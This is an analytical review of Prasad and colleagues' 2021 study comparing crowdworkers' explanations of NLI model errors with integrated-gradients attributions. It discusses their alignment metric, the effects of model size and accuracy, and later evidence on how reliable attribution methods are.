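# Do human explanations of model behavior match the model? The study by Prasad and colleagues (2021)

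## The question, the explanations and the attribution method

Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2021), in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?*, tested whether the words people name when they explain a language model's decision are the words the model is sensitive to. They took explanations that online workers had written about a model's mistakes and turned each one into a score for every word of the input. Then they correlated those scores with the results of integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word affected the model's answer. The agreement, which they call importance alignment, was modest and mostly weaker in large models than in smaller ones of the same design.

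The six authors were Grusha Prasad of Johns Hopkins University, Yixin Nie and Mohit Bansal of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and Robin Jia, Douwe Kiela and Adina Williams of Facebook AI Research. Their paper exists in two versions. Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) posted the first in December 2020 under the same title. It has two alignment metrics and six models, the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. All six are transformers, the neural network design behind today's language models, though they are tiny by current standards. The published version appeared in November 2021 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting neural networks, and has three metrics and eight models. The two added models are a recurrent network, an older design that processes a sentence word by word, and a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. Prasad and colleagues also softened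 their description of the relationship between a model's accuracy and its alignment, from "orthogonal" in the 2020 abstract to "complementary" in the 2021 abstract.

### Why the match matters

Prasad and colleagues were motivated partly by a practical concern, that people who can predict a model's behavior make better use of it. They drew on a line of work by Gagan Bansal (not Mohit Bansal, who was on their own team). In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) paid workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgment and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also decline Marvin's advice and have the answer computed, for no gain or loss. The workers had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning where Marvin failed,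 for instance on small circles.

Over many rounds, the average worker came closer to the best possible earnings. Workers also scored higher when one simple rule described Marvin's failures than when it took two. Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably makes the learning curve look better than it was, but the direction of the result is believable. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) also concludes that users with an accurate picture of a system's reliability know when to trust its advice. Prasad and colleagues also quote *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) for the view that "predictable performance is worth a slight sacrifice in AI accuracy".

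None of this work is about words, though. Marvin's partners had to learn when it failed, which a person can do well even with a wrong idea of why it failed. Prasad and colleagues assume that someone with a good theory of a model will also spot its errors and debug it more easily. This assumption seems reasonable, but the assembly-line game did not test it. They also concede that people may come to trust a system too much.

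They also worried that a model can be right for reasons nobody expects. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models which judge whether one sentence follows from another were using shortcuts, such as answering yes whenever the two sentences share their words. That shortcut often works on ordinary test data, but it fails on a pair like "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". McCoy and colleagues built a test set full of cases where the shortcuts fail, and BERT, then among the best models available, did very poorly on it. Accuracy on ordinary test data had not revealed this problem, but comparing what people expect a model to rely on with what it does rely on might have.

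### Natural language inference

Prasad and colleagues used the same task as that experiment, natural language inference (NLI). A model reads a premise, also called the context, and a hypothesis, then decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their workers a photo caption as the premise: "Two dogs are running through a field."

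| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction |

The gold label is the answer that counts as correct. Bowman and colleagues built SNLI, a dataset of roughly 570,000 pairs. They sent about a tenth of the pairs to four extra annotators, and the gold label for those pairs was whichever label at least three of the five people chose. All five agreed on only 58% of these pairs, so the gold label is sometimes a majority opinion.

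Many SNLI examples also contain words that hint at the correct label. Words like "nobody" and "sleeping" occur mostly in contradictions, and a model can reach 67% accuracy without the premise, compared with about a third for guessing.

### Explanations from people trying to fool a model

*Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), by Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), was an attempt to build a harder dataset, and the alignment study uses its explanations. A crowdworker received a context of several sentences and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis meant to fit that label. A model classified the pair, and the worker saw the probability it assigned to each label. If the model chose the target label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Once the model erred, the worker wrote down why.

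Two other people then labeled the pair, with a third to break ties. If they could not agree, Nie and colleagues discarded the example. The verifiers could overrule the writer's label. They checked the labels, but the paper describes no comparable check on the written reasons.

The adversary model, which workers tried to fool, changed between rounds. In round 1 it was BERT-Large, trained on SNLI and on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text. Rounds 2 and 3 used ensembles of RoBERTa models, which Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) identify as RoBERTa-Large in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*. These models were also trained on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and on ANLI examples from earlier rounds. The adversaries became harder to fool. Verified errors fell from 18.3% of examples in round 1 to 8.6% in round 3, while the average number of tries rose from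 3.4 to 6.4.

In the later rounds, Nie and colleagues picked a model from the ensemble at random for each turn, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single network. This was sensible for building a benchmark, but it makes the workers' reasons harder to treat as theories about a particular model, since the model could change from one attempt to the next. Prasad and colleagues also did not measure the models the workers had tried to fool. They trained their own and mostly read the explanations as expectations about models in general.

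One reason from round 3 shows what they hoped to find. In the context, a man called Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing in a survey, and in the hypothesis he gave some of it. The gold label is contradiction, but the model predicted entailment. The worker first defended the label (Greg gave all of it, not some) and then explained the model's error in terms of specific words, writing that the system could not tell much difference between "some" and "all".

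The obvious alternative was e-SNLI, a much larger collection that Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) made by adding explanations to SNLI. Their workers saw a premise, a hypothesis and the gold label, highlighted the words they thought essential to the label, and wrote a sentence using at least half of the highlighted words. When a man is holding a stick and the hypothesis calls him "empty-handed", a typical explanation is that holding a stick means using one's hands. No model was involved, so these explanations justify only the correct label and don't explain any model's behavior. The highlighting rules also shaped the result, because Camburu and colleagues let workers mark only words in the hypothesis for neutral pairs.

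Prasad and colleagues preferred ANLI because fooling a model makes people think about how it decides, and because ANLI's instructions asked for the likely cause of the error as well as the case for the gold label. In practice, ANLI differs less from e-SNLI than this suggests. Nie and colleagues print twelve examples with their reasons, and only three mention the system. For the hypothesis that a lamppost was stationary, the whole reason is "Lampposts don't typically move." The twelve examples were chosen for illustration and are not a representative sample, but they suggest that many ANLI reasons, like those in e-SNLI, argue for the right answer. ANLI also has no highlighted words, so Prasad and colleagues had to derive word scores from free text, which they did in three ways.

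### Integrated gradients

The comparison also needs a measure of what the model was sensitive to. Feature attribution methods score each input word for its influence on a model's output. Prasad and colleagues used integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

A plain gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly. It fails wherever the output has leveled off. Take a network with a single input, whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although nothing else could have raised the output. IG avoids this by collecting gradients along the whole way from a blank input, the baseline, to the real one:

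$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here F is the model's output for one label, x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. For the i-th number in the input, the formula averages the gradient of F with respect to that number along the straight line from x′ to x, then multiplies the average by the difference between the number's values in x and x′.

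For example, let F(a, b) = ab, with the real input at (2, 3) and the baseline at (0, 0). The inputs along the path are (2α, 3α).

- The gradient with respect to a is b, which is 3α on the path and averages 3/2. Multiplied by the distance of 2, this gives a a score of 3.
- The gradient with respect to b is a, which is 2α on the path and averages 1. Multiplied by the distance of 3, this gives b a score of 3 as well.

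The scores total 6, which matches the output's rise from 0 to 6. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that IG scores always add up to the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the baseline, a property they call completeness. Multiplying each input by its gradient at the end point would have given scores of 6 and 6, which total twice the change in output.

In the same example, the product is zero unless both inputs are present, but the even split of 3 and 3 does not show that dependence. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that they had not addressed interactions between inputs. Such interactions are common in NLI. In Greg's case, for example, "some" is a problem only because the context has "all".

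To process text, a language model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and IG produces a score for every number in the list. Adding these scores gives one score per token, and the token scores still add up to the total change in output. For the blank input, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros. They argue that zero reasonably represents the absence of information, even though no real sentence produces such an input, because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps along the path, and 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the exact value.

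Prasad and colleagues chose IG because they believed its axioms make it "both interpretable and faithful". Other researchers had argued that attention weights, the numbers a transformer uses to mix information between words, could mislead, as could methods such as LIME and SHAP, which alter the input and measure how the output changes, so Prasad and colleagues were wary of both. They add that any faithful method could replace IG. The axioms support the choice of IG, but only to a point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, notes that several different sets of axioms single out IG, but each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

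### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities of explanations that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and researchers commonly measure it by its agreement with human explanations. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce sentences that sound right but may not describe what the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such an explanation next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes it describes the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the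 worst case in that situation, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Researchers have not settled on what should replace it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can only assess it through proxies whose results vary across tasks and models.

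Importance alignment is a correlation between IG scores and human explanations. Researchers would normally use such a correlation to measure the plausibility of IG. Prasad and colleagues instead take IG as the record of what the model did and use the correlation to assess whether the human explanations are faithful to the model. This reading holds only as far as IG is itself faithful. A low correlation could mean that the workers misjudged the model or that the IG scores did not reflect what it did, and the correlation alone does not distinguish between the two.

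## How the alignment score is computed

For each example, Prasad and colleagues correlate the model's sensitivity to each token with the importance that the worker's explanation seems to give it. They compute the same correlation using an explanation written for a different example, subtract it from the first, and average the differences over examples. They use only examples that the model got wrong, because ANLI workers wrote explanations only after fooling the adversary model.

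### Model importance

A token's model importance is the absolute value of its IG score for the gold label. A positive score means that the token pushed the model towards the gold label, and a negative score means that it pushed the model away. Prasad and colleagues dropped the sign because they could not tell which words should have positive scores. ANLI reasons mix arguments for the gold label with guesses about why the model erred, and the dataset doesn't separate them. The measure therefore misses cases where a worker is right that a word matters but wrong about its direction. If a worker thinks "some" should lead a model to contradiction, IG scores of +0.3 and −0.3 count as equally good agreement.

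Because IG is computed for the gold label and the model got every scored example wrong, IG measures each word's influence on a label the model did not predict. A word that raised the model's output for the wrong label gets a high score only if it also changed the output for the gold label.

### Three ways to score an explanation

Prasad and colleagues considered asking people directly which words they expected to matter. They write that annotators would ideally know what IG is and predict its scores, but most non-experts could not do this well. Instead, they started from written explanations and used three methods to convert them into token scores, which they call oracle importance.

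The hard oracle gives a token 1 if it also appears in the explanation and is not a stop word (a very common word such as "the" or "to"), and 0 otherwise. An ANLI example from Nie and colleagues illustrates this. The context, a short biography of the Mexican journalist Roberto Javier Mora García, mentions "his assassination". The hypothesis is "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." The gold label is entailment, but the model predicted neutral. The worker explained that the man was assassinated, so another person must have "laid waste to him", and added that the system probably did not recognize the phrase "laid waste".

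| Word in the input | Wording in the explanation | Hard oracle |
|---|---|---|
| laid, waste | laid waste | 1 |
| Roberto, Javier, Mora | the same | 1 |
| assassination | assassinated | 0 |
| individual | person | 0 |

The hard oracle marks the phrase central to the worker's theory but misses "assassination", which the argument for entailment depends on. It also marks the journalist's name, which the worker probably used only to say whom the sentence was about.

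The worker in this example thinks the model did *not* understand "laid waste". If so, the phrase may have had little effect on the model, and a low IG score would support the worker's theory. But the hard oracle counts a low score as disagreement. The theory does not clearly predict a low score, because an unfamiliar phrase can also have a large effect on a model. Still, a worker cannot use a list of important words to say that the model overlooked something.

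The soft oracle is meant to capture synonyms, pronouns and paraphrases. Prasad and colleagues train a second model with the same architecture as the one they are scoring, and give it the explanation along with the context and hypothesis. It predicts both the NLI label and whether the explanation belongs to the example, giving six possible joint labels. They train it on 19,043 examples, pairing each one once with its own explanation and once with a random one. The absolute IG scores of this second model serve as the oracle importance. In principle, the model could learn that "person" in the explanation refers to "individual" in the hypothesis.

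For the expert oracle, three of the paper's authors read the input, the gold label and the explanation, and marked the tokens they believed the worker had considered important. A token's score is the share of the three who marked it, so a token marked by two of them gets 0.67. This was slow work, and they did it for only 60 examples, 20 from each ANLI round. Every model had got all 60 wrong.

### From correlations to ΔA

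For each example, Prasad and colleagues compute the Pearson correlation r between model importance and oracle importance. With the hard oracle, r is positive when the words named in the explanation have a higher average model importance than the other words. They then apply the Fisher transform, arctanh(r), which stretches values near −1 and 1 and brings the distribution closer to the normal distribution their statistical tests assume.

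They do the same with an explanation drawn at random from another example. This baseline should remove agreement that has nothing to do with the explanation's content. A model might always give high scores to certain positions, for instance, or to a frequent word like "the". The reported score is the average difference, converted back to the scale of a correlation:

$$\Delta A = \tanh\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\big[\operatorname{arctanh}(r_{\text{true}}) - \operatorname{arctanh}(r_{\text{random}})\big]\right)$$

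Here D is the set of examples, r_true is the correlation with the worker's own explanation, and r_random is the correlation with the random one.

Take an invented input of six tokens with model importance 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.10.

- The true explanation names tokens 1 and 3. Their average importance is 0.20, against 0.15 for the other four, and r is 0.26.
- The random explanation happens to name tokens 2 and 6. Their average is 0.15, against 0.175 for the others, and r is −0.13.
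- The Fisher transforms are 0.27 and −0.13. They differ by 0.40, and tanh(0.40) gives a ΔA of 0.38.

A third of this ΔA comes from the random explanation's negative correlation. Such chance correlations should average out over many examples, but they may not do so completely over only 60.

### Do the oracles measure the same thing?

The hard and soft oracles ranked tokens quite differently from the experts, so they are weak substitutes for expert judgment. Their rank correlations with the expert oracle were 0.24 and 0.14, respectively, and their correlation with each other was 0.11. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that neither automatic measure is a perfect proxy, but argue that this does not matter because their conclusions hold for all three oracles. This is a fair defense of the comparisons between models, but not of the size of ΔA, which depends heavily on the oracle. The expert oracle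 is probably the best of the three, though the experts were also guessing what someone else was thinking.

The soft oracle also depends on the second model having learned its task. Prasad and colleagues state that the second models were at least as accurate as the models they scored. This is roughly true for the transformers. The ELECTRA-Large version reached 75% on the six-way task, compared with 58% for the original model on ordinary NLI, and the version for BERT-Base, the weakest transformer, reached 45%, compared with 48%. But the recurrent version reached only 21%, compared with 40% for the original, and the bag-of-words version 19%, compared with 36%. Guessing among six labels would give about 17%, so the soft-oracle scores for these two models come from networks that had learned almost nothing about how an explanation relates to its input.

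Many ANLI reasons argue for the gold label, so a model that reads the reason can often infer the label from it. This may partly explain the large models' high accuracy. If so, their IG scores for the context and hypothesis may not reflect what the worker thought important there.

### What the random baseline leaves in

The baseline in these formulas also seems to have a weakness. A random explanation concerns a different passage, so it will rarely contain the input's content words, while the true explanation nearly always will. A model can therefore get a positive ΔA just by being more sensitive to content words than to words like "of", whichever content words the worker named.

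Suppose an input has three content words with a model importance of 0.30 each and three stop words with 0.03 each. An explanation that names any two of the content words has an r of 0.71. If the random explanation shares one content word with the input, its r is 0.45, and ΔA is 0.38, the same as in the earlier example. But the three content words are equally important to the model, so the worker's choice among them didn't affect the result. A stricter baseline would mark the same number of other content words from the same input, which would reduce ΔA to zero here. The problem is worst for the hard oracle, because the soft oracle gives every token a score even when the explanation is random.

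A random explanation often shares no content words with the input. Every hard-oracle score is then 0, and the correlation is undefined because the scores do not vary. Prasad and colleagues do not say whether they dropped such cases or counted them as zero. In the example above, counting them as zero would give a ΔA of 0.71. They also do not explain how they obtained expert scores for inputs paired with random explanations.

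### Whose errors the explanations describe

Prasad and colleagues scored different models from the adversaries whose errors the workers were explaining. The scored models had trained on all three rounds of ANLI, including the kinds of example the adversaries had mislabeled. A scored model may also make a different mistake on the same example. The adversary labeled the "laid waste" pair neutral, and a model that labeled it a contradiction would presumably have done so for another reason.

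Nie and colleagues offer some support for reading the explanations as expectations about models in general. The RoBERTa ensembles of rounds 2 and 3 scored about 20% on the test sets collected against them, below the 33% expected from guessing, even though workers had faced a randomly chosen member at each turn. Nie and colleagues conclude that workers had found weaknesses of a whole class of models, but the members of each ensemble differed only in their random seeds. The weaknesses carried over less well across architectures. BERT-Large, the adversary in round 1, scored zero on that round's test set by design, while a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI got 48% right. Computing the alignment score for the adversaries themselves would have tested more directly whether the workers understood them.

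### Does IG track what a model relies on?

ΔA also depends on IG correctly identifying the words a model relied on, and other attribution methods often pick out different words. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared the rankings that several methods produced for DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. IG and LIME agreed at 0.18 on MultiNLI and 0.15 on SNLI. IG agreed much better with Grad-SHAP, at 0.48 and 0.39, but Grad-SHAP is itself based on IG. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compares five methods other than IG, and even the best-matched pairs have an average agreement of only about 0.3. Replacing IG with another method could therefore change the alignment scores considerably.

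To tell which method is wrong when methods disagree, researchers need a model whose important words they already know. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) made such models by training them on data with artificial tokens that gave away the label. These models got almost every artificial test example right, while models without this training scored 50%, so the trained models must have relied on the planted tokens. Bastings and colleagues then checked how often each method ranked the planted token first. The results for the simplest shortcut, a single token, were as follows.

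| Model and method | SST2 (short film reviews) | IMDB (long film reviews) | Toxicity (Wikipedia comments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, IG from a zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, IG from a zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| BERT, IG from a mask-token baseline | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| BERT, size of the plain gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

I find this the most worrying evidence for the alignment study.

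Bastings and colleagues tested IG with a zero baseline, the method Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text, on models whose answers were decided by planted tokens. On two of the three datasets, it usually missed the token that decided BERT's answer, though it worked almost perfectly on a recurrent network. Prasad and colleagues do not state which baseline they used. If IG is unreliable, its correlation with the workers' explanations moves towards zero even where the workers are right, and if its reliability varies between models, some of the differences in ΔA may come from IG. However, the planted tokens are artificial, and Bastings and colleagues tested sentiment and toxicity classifiers, not NLI models.

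Another kind of test removes words and measures how the model's confidence changes. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, kept only the words that IG ranked highest and found that BERT's confidence on SNLI fell by 44 points on average. A random search found sets of words that could be kept with no drop in confidence. The comparison favors the search, which tried many random sets and kept the one that did best on the test itself. Hase and colleagues warn that inputs with missing words are unlike those the model was trained on, so its response to them may partly depend on accidents such as its random starting weights.

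How words are removed also matters. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the fifth of words with the highest attention weights and compared them with random sets of the same size. For a Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI, the high-attention words beat the random sets in 86% of comparisons when the other words were deleted, but in only 43% when the other words were replaced with words from other examples.

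IG does better in some recent tests. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, combined two removal tests into one score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On questions about a passage, IG scored 62, compared with 2 for random words and −3 for the plain gradient. Their method scored 75, and averaging attention weights scored 72. They removed words by setting their embeddings to zero, which is also IG's usual baseline, so the test may favor IG somewhat.

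Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, applied IG to small edits inside two language models and then undid edits one at a time. The median correlation between IG scores and the effects of undoing the edits was 0.58 in one model and 0.68 in the other. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports weaker results for features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into simpler parts. IG's correlation with the size of a feature's effect was about 0.28, and it did not reliably predict the effect's direction. Neither experiment scored input words, but the second gives some reason to think that Prasad and colleagues lost little by dropping the sign.

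There is also a theoretical objection. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who sees only a feature's attribution score and must decide whether the model's output changes when that feature changes slightly. They prove a limit for every method that is complete, like IG, and linear, meaning that when a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get alone. For such methods,

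$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a real dependence, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. A coin flip has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5, and no method of using the scores is guaranteed to do better.

To see why, suppose a model F takes a single number, the input is 1, and the baseline is 0. By completeness, the IG score equals F(1) − F(0), however F behaves near 1. If F(1) and F(0) are equal, the score is zero whether F is flat or steep around 1. The proof extends this idea to show that a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one with any chosen behavior near the input and any chosen score, because the model's output can vary as needed between the baseline and the input. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes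 a related failure in language models, where IG gives a token too little credit because the integration path passes through regions where the output barely changes.

The theorem covers the worst case, so IG might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight datasets of tables and images, and IG was still close to random guessing, but they did not test text. They also asked about the effect of slight changes to the input, while the question that matters for ΔA is closer to whether a word's presence made a difference. IG suits that question better because it compares the input with a blank one, and the results on Llama suggest that it can be informative there.

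A high ΔA would not prove that IG identifies the words the model relies on, either. Basu and Chakraborty tested three language models on e-SNLI and found no detectable correlation in any of them between how well an attribution matched the words people had highlighted and how well it did on their removal test.

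## What the eight models showed, and later tests

Prasad and colleagues trained each of the eight models five times on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI, using a different random seed each time, and averaged the scores. The large version of each transformer has roughly three times as many parameters as its base version. The two simpler models, a recurrent network and a bag-of-words model, both started from BERT's word embeddings. The recurrent network was an LSTM, which passes information from word to word, with three layers that read the text in both directions. The bag-of-words model took the largest value among all the words for each number in the embeddings.

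Prasad and colleagues computed ΔA on each model's errors in ANLI's development set. Different models fail on different examples, so the researchers repeated the analysis on the 60 expert-annotated examples, which all eight models got wrong.

| Model | ANLI accuracy (%) | ΔA, hard oracle | ΔA, soft oracle | ΔA, expert oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 48.0 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 50.5 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
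| ELECTRA-Base | 52.3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| BERT-Large | 49.2 | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 55.4 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA-Large | 58.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Recurrent network | 40.0 | 0.14 | −0.003 | 0.29 |
| Bag of words | 35.8 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The accuracy column covers the whole development set. BERT-Base has the highest alignment under every oracle, and its 0.39 is the highest score in the table. To see how large that is, suppose that the random explanations had a correlation of zero, so that ΔA equals the correlation with the true explanation, and that the three experts all marked the same fifth of the tokens. The marked tokens would then average about one standard deviation higher in model importance than the unmarked ones, and the marks would account for about 15% of the variation in importance between tokens (0.39 squared). For ELECTRA-Large, at 0.20,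 the gap would be half a standard deviation and the share 4%. So even at the highest score, the explanation, or at least the experts' reading of it, leaves out most of what makes some tokens more important to the model than others.

Under the expert oracle, every model except the bag of words scored significantly above zero. Under the soft oracle, none of the large transformers did, and under the hard oracle only BERT-Large did. Whether the workers' explanations reflect a large model's sensitivities at all therefore depends on how one turns the explanations into scores.

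### Model size

The base version scored higher than the large version in all three families, whichever oracle Prasad and colleagues used. Under the expert oracle, the gaps were 0.12 for BERT, 0.10 for RoBERTa and 0.13 for ELECTRA. But these are only three pairs of models. If size made no difference and each comparison were a coin flip, the base version would still win all three one time in eight.

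Prasad and colleagues tested the difference with a regression that predicts each example's gap between the true and random correlations (after the Fisher transform) from the model's size, its family, and the interaction between the two. The regression lets both the average gap and the effect of size vary by example. The size effect was significant under every oracle. Because the regression treats examples, not models, as the sample, the p-values are good evidence that the same models would differ in the same way on other ANLI examples, but not evidence about other models.

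The regression also takes BERT as its reference family, so the coefficient labeled as the effect of size is the effect in BERT only. The effect in RoBERTa or ELECTRA is that coefficient plus the interaction term. For RoBERTa under the soft oracle, the effect is very small, with the base version scoring 0.02 and the large version 0.01 over all wrong examples. For the same reason, Prasad and colleagues overstate their finding that BERT models align better than the other two families at both sizes. This is wrong under the soft oracle, where BERT-Large has the lowest score of the three large models.

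Model family seems to matter about as much as size. Over all wrong examples, BERT-Large had a hard-oracle score of 0.18, compared with 0.17 for ELECTRA-Base and 0.11 for RoBERTa-Base.

Anyone who consults the appendix of the paper should know that its table of regression coefficients probably contains two misprints.

- It gives the effect of size under the hard oracle, over all wrong examples, as −0.32. BERT-Base scored 0.21 on that measure, so an effect of −0.32 would put BERT-Large at about −0.11, but its reported score is 0.18. A coefficient of −0.032 fits, and it also reproduces the RoBERTa and ELECTRA gaps once the interaction terms are added.
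- The expert-oracle coefficients for the two simpler models, −0.184 and −0.080, are identical to the hard-oracle coefficients for the same 60 examples. The expert scores imply differences from BERT-Base of about −0.37 for the bag of words and −0.11 for the recurrent network, so someone probably copied the wrong column.

Neither slip changes the direction of a result, but the second leaves the paper without a usable test of whether BERT-Base beats the recurrent network under the expert oracle.

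The recurrent network is the main exception to a simple relationship between model size and alignment. Its expert-oracle score of 0.29 is higher than that of every large transformer, and its hard-oracle score of 0.14 is higher than RoBERTa-Base's 0.10. The paper's introduction nevertheless states that both non-transformer models had lower alignment than the base transformers. The scores support the narrower claim in the results section that both were below BERT-Base. The recurrent network did score about zero under the soft oracle, but the second model used for that oracle had barely learned its task.

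Prasad and colleagues do not offer a mechanism for the size effect. They ask whether it extends to transformers smaller than BERT-Base, and whether the relationship stops holding at some number of parameters. Large models may rely on words people don't think of, or IG may work less well on them. Bastings and colleagues found IG nearly perfect on a recurrent network but poor on BERT, so the recurrent network here may have done well partly because its IG scores were more accurate. If IG is also less accurate on a large transformer than on a base one, that would explain the size effect too, but nobody seems to have tested this on these models.

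### Accuracy

The large transformers were more accurate but less aligned, so Prasad and colleagues checked whether accuracy and alignment are negatively correlated in general. Across all eight models, the correlation between ANLI accuracy and expert-oracle ΔA was 0.42 (p = 0.008). This positive correlation was due to the bag-of-words model, which ranked last on both measures. Without that model, the correlation was −0.04 for the expert oracle, −0.09 for the hard oracle and 0.04 for the soft oracle.

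In the one remaining exception, hard-oracle ΔA correlated with accuracy at 0.39 (p = 0.01) over all wrong examples. The bag-of-words model probably accounts for much of this correlation, because it again ranked last on both measures, but Prasad and colleagues do not report the figure without that model.

With so few models, a correlation near zero is weak evidence that there is no relationship. The p-values in the paper correspond to about 40 data points, which is what eight models with five seeds each would give, or 35 without the bag-of-words model. If those 35 points were independent, a correlation of −0.04 would be compatible with a true value between about −0.37 and 0.30. The real range is wider because five training runs of the same model resemble each other.

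Without the two simpler models, the averages in the table above give a correlation between accuracy and ΔA of −0.83 for the expert oracle, −0.77 for the hard oracle and −0.39 for the soft oracle. Adding the recurrent network, which has low accuracy and middling alignment, weakens the expert figure to −0.52. Prasad and colleagues instead correlated individual training runs, where random variation between seeds tends to pull a correlation towards zero. Six averages are too few to establish a trade-off, and the pattern is partly due to the size effect, since the two most accurate transformers are both large. Still, "accuracy does not predict alignment" describes the mixed group of architectures better than it describes the transformers alone.

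### HANS

Prasad and colleagues also compared alignment with accuracy on HANS, a test set that McCoy and colleagues built from cases where three common shortcuts fail. A model may assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words, any unbroken stretch of its words, or any complete phrase or clause inside it. But "The dog near the cat slept" doesn't entail the stretch "the cat slept", and "If the dog barked, the cat ran" doesn't entail the clause "the dog barked".

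Most people presumably don't expect a model to use such shortcuts, so a model that decides the way people expect should avoid them and do well on HANS. But HANS accuracy did not correlate significantly with ΔA on the 60 examples. The correlation was 0.04 under the hard oracle, −0.21 under the soft oracle and 0.23 under the expert oracle.

The appendix breaks the results down by shortcut. Of the 20 HANS correlations it lists, one reaches the usual 5% threshold, which is what chance alone would produce. It is −0.39, for the soft oracle and the shortcut based on unbroken stretches of words, and is in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Under the expert oracle, the correlation is positive for HANS as a whole but negative for each of the three shortcuts. This is impossible if the overall accuracy is the average of the three, so the separate figures may cover only the examples where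 the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Prasad and colleagues attribute the null result to a mismatch between two ideas of human-likeness. HANS tests whether a model follows general rules, such as not relying on word overlap, whereas people wrote the ANLI explanations about single examples, with no general rule in mind. Prasad and colleagues suggest using both kinds of test together.

This is reasonable, but there is a simpler reason to expect no correlation. Take the premise "the dog chased the cat" and the hypothesis "the cat chased the dog". A model that only checks whether the words overlap will be sensitive to "dog", "chased" and "cat", and so will a model that works out who chased whom. The two models differ in how they combine the words, but absolute word scores don't capture that, and neither does the explanation once an oracle has reduced it to word scores. ΔA could therefore be high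 for a model that uses exactly the shortcuts HANS was designed to expose. This is a serious limit, because part of the reason for measuring alignment was to catch models that are right for the wrong reasons.

### Tests on other models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the ΔA measurement on larger models, including in 2025 and 2026. But a few later studies measure how closely the words that matter to a model match the words people mark, and how that match changes with the model's size or accuracy.

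Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, come closest to addressing the question about size. They used four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a later relative of BERT, and explained 100 predictions per dataset with LIME. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behavior around one input and uses its weights as word scores. They took the highest-scoring words, as many as people highlight on average, and compared them with the words the human annotator highlighted. The overlap is the number of words on both lists divided by the number of different words on the two lists combined. If each list has five words and they share two, the overlap is 2/8, or 0.25.

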